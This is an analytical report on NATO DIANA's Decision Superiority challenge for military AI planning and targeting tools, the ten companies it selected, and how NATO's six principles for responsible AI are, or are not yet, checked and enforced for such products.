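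NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) uses an imaginary crisis in the Baltic to illustrate what DIANA wants to add. Radar detects a fast drone near a civilian airport but cannot identify whose it is. The platform combines the radar track with coarse video, calculates a high probability that the drone is hostile, and requests a commander's permission to neutralise it. Meanwhile, someone has cut an undersea cable. The platform links the cut to two ships that have changed course nearby, then finds that they are heading for a second cable. Naval commanders use simulation tools to work out within minutes which of their forces could intercept the ships first.

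In this scenario, a person still authorises the attack on the drone, and analysts check the data's source and reliability. But the commander has little time and depends heavily on the platform's estimate. If the drone turns out to be a hobbyist's, shooting it down beside an airport could itself be dangerous. An AI tool that speeds up this decision is therefore useful only if its probabilities are accurate, including in situations unlike those in its training data.

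### Ten companies for NATO's operational command

DIANA opened the Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters challenge on 20 April 2026 and gave companies about two weeks to apply. It asked for AI, machine learning and related software in three areas: modelling and simulation, wargaming, and support for targeting. The targeting support it sought included help with identifying and prioritising targets, assigning forces to them and deciding whether to engage.

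The first Dynamic Challenge differed from the yearly programme in more than its subject:

| | Yearly programme | Decision Superiority challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum technology readiness | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Main activity | Training and mentoring through an accelerator site | Workshops with NATO commands |
| First round of scoring includes | Dual-use potential | Ability to improve existing platforms |
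| Use of the €100,000 | Taking part and developing the product | Integrating and demonstrating the product |
| Follow-on stage | Mission Track for a few | None |

Level 7 roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. DIANA chose this threshold because it wanted software that armed forces could start using within months, according to its *DIANA’s Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge*.

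On 9 July DIANA announced the ten companies. Biggs (2026), in *NATO DIANA selects ten innovators for its decision superiority challenge*, described what each one makes:

| Company | Product |
|---|---|
| Decent Cybersecurity | Tools for detecting cyber threats and weaknesses |
| ETE Technology | Defence and security software |
| Flai | AI that turns laser scans of terrain into maps |
| Grist Mill Exchange | A marketplace where governments buy commercial data |
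| Hadean | AI-powered simulations that generate and compare military plans |
| Levato | Software for planning, command and coordination between units |
| Matrix Pro Sims | Simulators for military training |
| Onebrief | Shared planning software for military staffs |
| Picogrid | Software and hardware that connect sensors, drones and robots |
| Watchtower Labs | An AI system for decision-making and collaboration |

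Judging by Biggs's descriptions, only three of the ten, Flai, Hadean and Watchtower Labs, are AI companies, though the others may use AI in their products. None of the descriptions mentions targeting. Most of the products seem closer to planning, simulation and data supply, though better maps and data could also be used for targeting.

In the first two months, the companies work with the commands to decide how staff would use each product. They also find out what it would take to get security approval for NATO's systems. This stage ends with an online pitch. The companies then connect their software to a cloud environment and demonstrate it to the commands, all within six months. They must pay a cloud provider from their €100,000.

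The cloud environment simulates platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO, so a product demonstrated there successfully would still need security approval and a contract before live use. DIANA could award the contract through its Rapid Adoption Service.

DIANA scheduled the demonstrations to take place by December 2026, and NATO commands will assess how useful each product could be in operations. It is unclear whether the demonstrations have happened yet.

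### Closer to operations and targeting

DIANA's main argument for the challenge is speed. Military planners still do much of their work by hand and in a fixed order, using data that may not keep up with events, so a plan can be out of date by the time it is ready. Hirani-Driver said at the launch that the challenge would let NATO forces outpace threats through better and faster decisions (NATO DIANA, 2026).

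Colonel Arnel David, who directs Task Force Maven at SHAPE, said it was the first time that operational staff had worked directly with DIANA and technology companies in this way (NATO DIANA, 2026). He wants to build prototypes quickly and "test with the people who fight". Working together like this could make it easier for a company to find a military buyer, because the potential user helps define the task before the company starts adapting its software.

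The Decision Superiority challenge also differs clearly from DIANA's first challenges. The pilot's energy challenge covered emergency power for civilian communities as well as military bases, and its undersea challenge included monitoring marine ecosystems. Decision Superiority is about military planning and targeting, and its published scoring criteria do not include dual-use potential.

The yearly programme is changing in the same direction, but less sharply. DIANA described the 2026 challenges as seeking "dual-use, deep tech" solutions, while the 2027 call covers "dual-use and defence-first technologies", according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*. Energy had its own challenge in each of the first three cohorts but has none for 2027, while air defence has one for the first time. DIANA still scores applicants to the yearly programme on dual-use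 potential.

Some of the early companies, however, were already working on combat technology in 2024. VistaReader's pilot proposal was a heads-up display that used drones and AI to show soldiers where friendly and enemy forces were. Neuromorphica listed "smart munitions" among the possible uses of its low-power AI chip. The bigger change is that DIANA now asks for help with targeting, on behalf of the command that would use it.

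Coverage of the challenge has not been very critical. Biggs's article, for example, consists mostly of DIANA's statements and descriptions of the companies. Project Maven, the American programme from which the platform takes its name, has been much more controversial. It began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone footage with AI. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested against working on military technology.

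NATO could also become dependent on one supplier. David describes Maven Smart System NATO as open and extensible, and DIANA says the new tools could also work with platforms that individual Allies use. If that is right, the challenge could give NATO more choice, because small companies could add functions that it would otherwise have to buy from Palantir. But if the companies design their products mainly around Palantir's platform, NATO may find that platform harder to replace later. Any contracts that follow the demonstrations should give a better idea of which is happening.

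## How NATO's principles for responsible AI apply to DIANA's companies

The Allies and NATO have committed to the alliance's principles for responsible military AI, so the principles apply to DIANA's companies only indirectly. Defence ministers endorsed them in October 2021 as part of NATO's first AI strategy and called them the Principles of Responsible Use.

### The six principles

The principles apply to all types of AI and at every stage of a product's life. In plain terms, NATO defines them as follows:

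- Lawfulness: developers and users follow national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use judgment and care, and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand the system well enough for their purposes, and reviewers can check its sources and methods.
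- Reliability: the system has a clearly defined job, and testers check that it does that job safely and securely throughout its life.
- Governability: people can supervise the system, notice unintended effects, and disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the system and its data.

NATO's principles require AI to be "appropriately" understandable and to allow "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, but the public summary gives no threshold for either and doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each attack. An Ally could reasonably expect more of a targeting tool than of one that schedules truck repairs, and two Allies could disagree about how much more.

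The commitment covers applications that Allies and NATO "develop and consider for deployment". The principles therefore apply to a company's product once a defence ministry or a NATO command considers using it. It is less clear whether they already apply while DIANA is paying the company to develop the product. DIANA is a NATO body, so one could argue that NATO is helping to develop the product, but the company does the work and keeps all the rights.

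NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024, mainly in response to generative AI. They kept the six principles and gave DIANA's test centres a larger role. They also listed the technical and governance difficulty of using civilian dual-use products in a military setting, which matters particularly for DIANA. But NATO asked little of the companies themselves. Under the strategy, Allies, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund can "encourage" industry to build AI in line with the principles.

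No later document appears to have changed the principles. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, still lists all six.

### From principles to checks

In October 2022, defence ministers endorsed a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board mainly plans to produce a certification standard for responsible AI and toolkits that help people follow it.

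The board first met on 7 February 2023 and started work on the standard, which was due by the end of that year. NATO wanted it to help companies as well as public institutions check that their AI projects were in line with international law and NATO's values. It would be a process standard, covering how an organisation develops and manages AI rather than setting a pass mark for each product.

NATO does not appear to have published the standard, almost three years after the deadline. Its timeline of innovation policy includes the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished a version for internal use, but a young company outside NATO could not check its product against that version.

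The toolkits are in a similar position. Mimi Nguyen, a NATO adviser on data and AI, still listed them among the board's aims in May 2024. In the slides *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (2024), Nguyen also described AI as "still a black box" and warned that the technology was developing faster than the rules for it.

| Part of the system | What NATO announced | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
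|---|---|---|
| Review Board | Endorsed in October 2022 | First met in February 2023; NATO still lists it |
| Certification standard | Due by the end of 2023 | No sign of publication |
| Toolkits | For NATO bodies, and for Allies that want them | No sign of publication |
| Self-assessments | Leaders of NATO's own AI projects complete them periodically | No published results |
| AI testing at DIANA's test centres | Part of an alliance-wide testing system | The centres operate, but no published test against the six principles |
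| Innovation Badges | A mark for products that have passed tests | First pilot expected in September 2026 |

NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, referred to dedicated DIANA test centres for AI, which would develop best practices for Allies. The 2024 revision instead relies on DIANA's general network and says that Allied testing facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application meets the principles. NATO also said in the revision that it still needed to better understand which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies existed.

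Some centres can already do part of this work, such as the one in Bucharest, which has tools for explaining AI output. But DIANA's *Test Centres* describes the network's services in general terms, such as testing products under different conditions and improving how well they work with other systems, and does not mention AI or the principles. Each company agrees its tests with DIANA in advance, so a centre would probably check for bias, or for how easily a user can override the system, only if the company or DIANA asked.

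The Innovation Badges could make such tests more common. Under NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), a product can earn a badge through tests at DIANA's centres, among other places, to show Allies that it has passed testing and security checks. NATO's description of the badges mentions only maturity, readiness and security. If a badge also covered the six principles, companies would have a commercial reason to meet them. The first pilot is for counter-drone systems and was waiting for member countries to agree on its governance, according to the UK Defence Journal. It is unclear whether the pilot has started.

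### What binds a DIANA company

DIANA's public documents discuss responsible technology in general terms but do not clearly require companies to follow the six principles. According to NATO's summary, DIANA's charter covers its mission, legal authority, finances, governance and network. The summary does not mention responsible AI, though the charter itself might.

In its call for the 2025 cohort, DIANA (2024) promised to be guided by principles of responsible technology development and to look for "effective, ethical and accountable" solutions. It did not name NATO's six principles or ask applicants to show that they met them. For the sensing and surveillance challenge, it listed balancing security with privacy and human rights among the things that a solution "may" do, so a company could presumably ignore this and still fit the challenge.

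The published criteria for choosing companies do not name the principles either. The closest criterion in the yearly programme is "DIANA suitability", which could include ethical concerns, but NATO DIANA does not explain the term in its outline of the process.

The criteria in DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* do not mention responsible use, despite the challenge's military focus. They cover innovation, technical maturity, integration with other software, military impact and the company's prospects. A product also needs security approval before live use, but this is not a check on responsible use, since a secure planning tool can still recommend bad plans. The challenge's separate terms and conditions may add other requirements.

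DIANA does not appear to have published the framework agreement that every selected company signs. NATO's auditors were examining DIANA's accounts and quoted only the parts of the later agreements on money and reporting, so the agreements could contain clauses on AI that the auditors had no reason to mention. NATO describes the companies' training only as a curriculum for dual-use companies, so it is also unclear whether the training covers the principles.

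When a company finds a military customer, the customer takes on clearer obligations. If a NATO command adopts an AI tool, the Review Board's terms of reference require the project's leader to assess periodically whether it follows the principles. NATO's own bodies must also comply with the certification standard "once issued". A command could pass these duties on to the company through the contract, for example by demanding test results or records of the training data.

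If the customer is an Ally, that country's national rules apply. Allies may use the Review Board's tools but are not required to. Britain, for example, has its own responsible AI policy, and the senior officers in charge of it report on their work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A DIANA company that sells the same software to Britain and to another Ally may therefore have to meet two sets of expectations.

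### Civilian sales and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can apply if a company also sells the system to civilians, which DIANA encourages. Mantacus's weapons detector, for example, would come under the Act if the company sold it to a stadium in the EU, even though Mantacus is American. The company's obligations would depend on the product's risk category. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027.

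### An illustration: testing a planning tool

Suppose a brigade has 48 hours to cross a river that the enemy is watching. An AI tool reads maps, unit reports and intelligence, and suggests three alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. For each one, it estimates the brigade's losses and the chance of crossing in time. It recommends the second plan. The staff compare all three, and the commander chooses.

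A test centre could examine the tool before any of this happens, but it could not do everything that the principles require:

| Principle | What a test centre could measure | What only the buyer or commander can ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | How often the tool suggests a plan that breaks a known restriction, such as firing on a hospital | The commander takes legal advice and judges whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive |
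| Responsibility and accountability | Whether the tool records who changed and approved each plan | A named person makes the decision and has enough time to do so |
| Explainability and traceability | Whether planners can find the data and assumptions behind a recommendation | The contract gives the buyer access to this information, and staff keep it |
| Reliability | Whether the estimates match results in simulations and exercises, including when data are missing or false | Staff use the tool only for its intended job, and the buyer pays for new tests after updates |
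| Governability | How quickly users can correct a plan or switch the tool off | Staff stay able to plan without it |
| Bias mitigation | Whether the plan changes when only the ethnicity of the local population changes | The buyer checks its own data, and staff question assumptions about local people |

Reliability is the easiest principle to express in numbers. If the tool gives each of 200 simulated plans an 80% chance of meeting its deadline, about 160 should meet it. If only 120 do, the tool is badly overconfident, and a commander who trusts its estimates will take more risk than intended.

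Even a good result would depend on the simulator's accuracy. If both the tool and the simulator underestimate how long tired soldiers need to build a bridge, their estimates will match but be wrong. Exercises with real soldiers could reveal the mistake, but an army is unlikely to stage 200 river crossings to test software.

Human oversight is harder to test, but a test centre could give planners 50 plans, ten of which contain a serious error, such as a bridge too weak for the brigade's tanks. It could then compare how many errors planners catch with and without the tool's explanations. A fluent but wrong explanation could persuade planners to accept a bad plan, so the tool would seem more explainable while making oversight worse.

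The planners would probably also catch more errors in a quiet laboratory than at three in the morning with an hour left to decide. The company and the test centre have little control over these conditions, but the commander can set the pace of work, and the buyer can decide how many trained planners remain to check the tool's suggestions.

### Enforcement, national discretion and speed

The weakest part of this system is enforcement. The leaders of NATO's AI projects assess their own work, and NATO has not publicly described any penalty for breaking the principles. Self-assessment can be useful because project leaders know their systems best, but they also have an interest in their projects going ahead.

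David van Weel, DIANA's former interim head, called the Allies "a trusted user" of AI because they share democratic values, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine also compared NATO's principles with similar ones the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and noted that NATO had a plan to verify that its members followed NATO's principles. Van Weel has a point, because courts, parliaments and journalists can hold democratic governments to account. But a well-meaning government can still buy a tool that gives bad estimates. The verification plan was meant to address that problem, but much of it still does not seem to be in place.

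NATO has good reason to keep some results secret, since a list of a planning tool's weaknesses would help an enemy. This is a weaker argument for withholding the certification standard or the number of projects NATO has assessed.

Critics can also object that the principles leave too much to individual governments. NATO answers that Allies develop almost all military capabilities nationally, so each is responsible for how it adopts new technology. This accurately describes how the alliance works, and a common baseline is probably the most that 32 governments could have agreed on. But the baseline is useful only if the governments continue to interpret it in roughly the same way.

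The United States and its European allies may be diverging on NATO's principles for responsible AI. Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue in the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) that the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy because of competition with China. They cite a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles. The US government's 2025 AI plan called on its armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*.

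This makes it riskier for European buyers to assume that a product meets their standards because another Ally uses it. It does not show that American products are less safe, and wanting to move faster is compatible with careful testing. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the greatest danger is instead that NATO's and the EU's rules and testing systems will drift apart without anyone managing the process. A small company could then have to pay for similar tests several times. In its 2025 adoption plan, NATO asks Allies to recognise one another's certification standards more quickly, but this is again voluntary.

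The same plan has increased the pressure for speed. It sets a target of 24 months for adopting a new technology, including about 12 months for testing and integration, and calls for governments to accept more risk. In the UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, a NATO official defended the target as achievable, saying the plan removes barriers that slow purchases.

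NATO's best reply to safety concerns is that the plan accepts only "acquisition and procedural risks", such as buying a product that disappoints, and requires Allies to follow the principles while they speed up adoption. The Review Board also argues that responsible practices make systems more reliable, which should help adoption. Both points are reasonable, but the certification standard is now more than 24 months behind schedule, and the plan allows only 24 months for adopting a product. If checks take this long to develop while purchases accelerate, Allies will have to rely on their own tests or on what companies tell them.

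The tools from the Decision Superiority challenge may be an early test of how this works in practice. NATO DIANA did not mention the principles when it announced that NATO commands would assess the tools, so a tool may not be checked against all six principles until after a command has adopted it.
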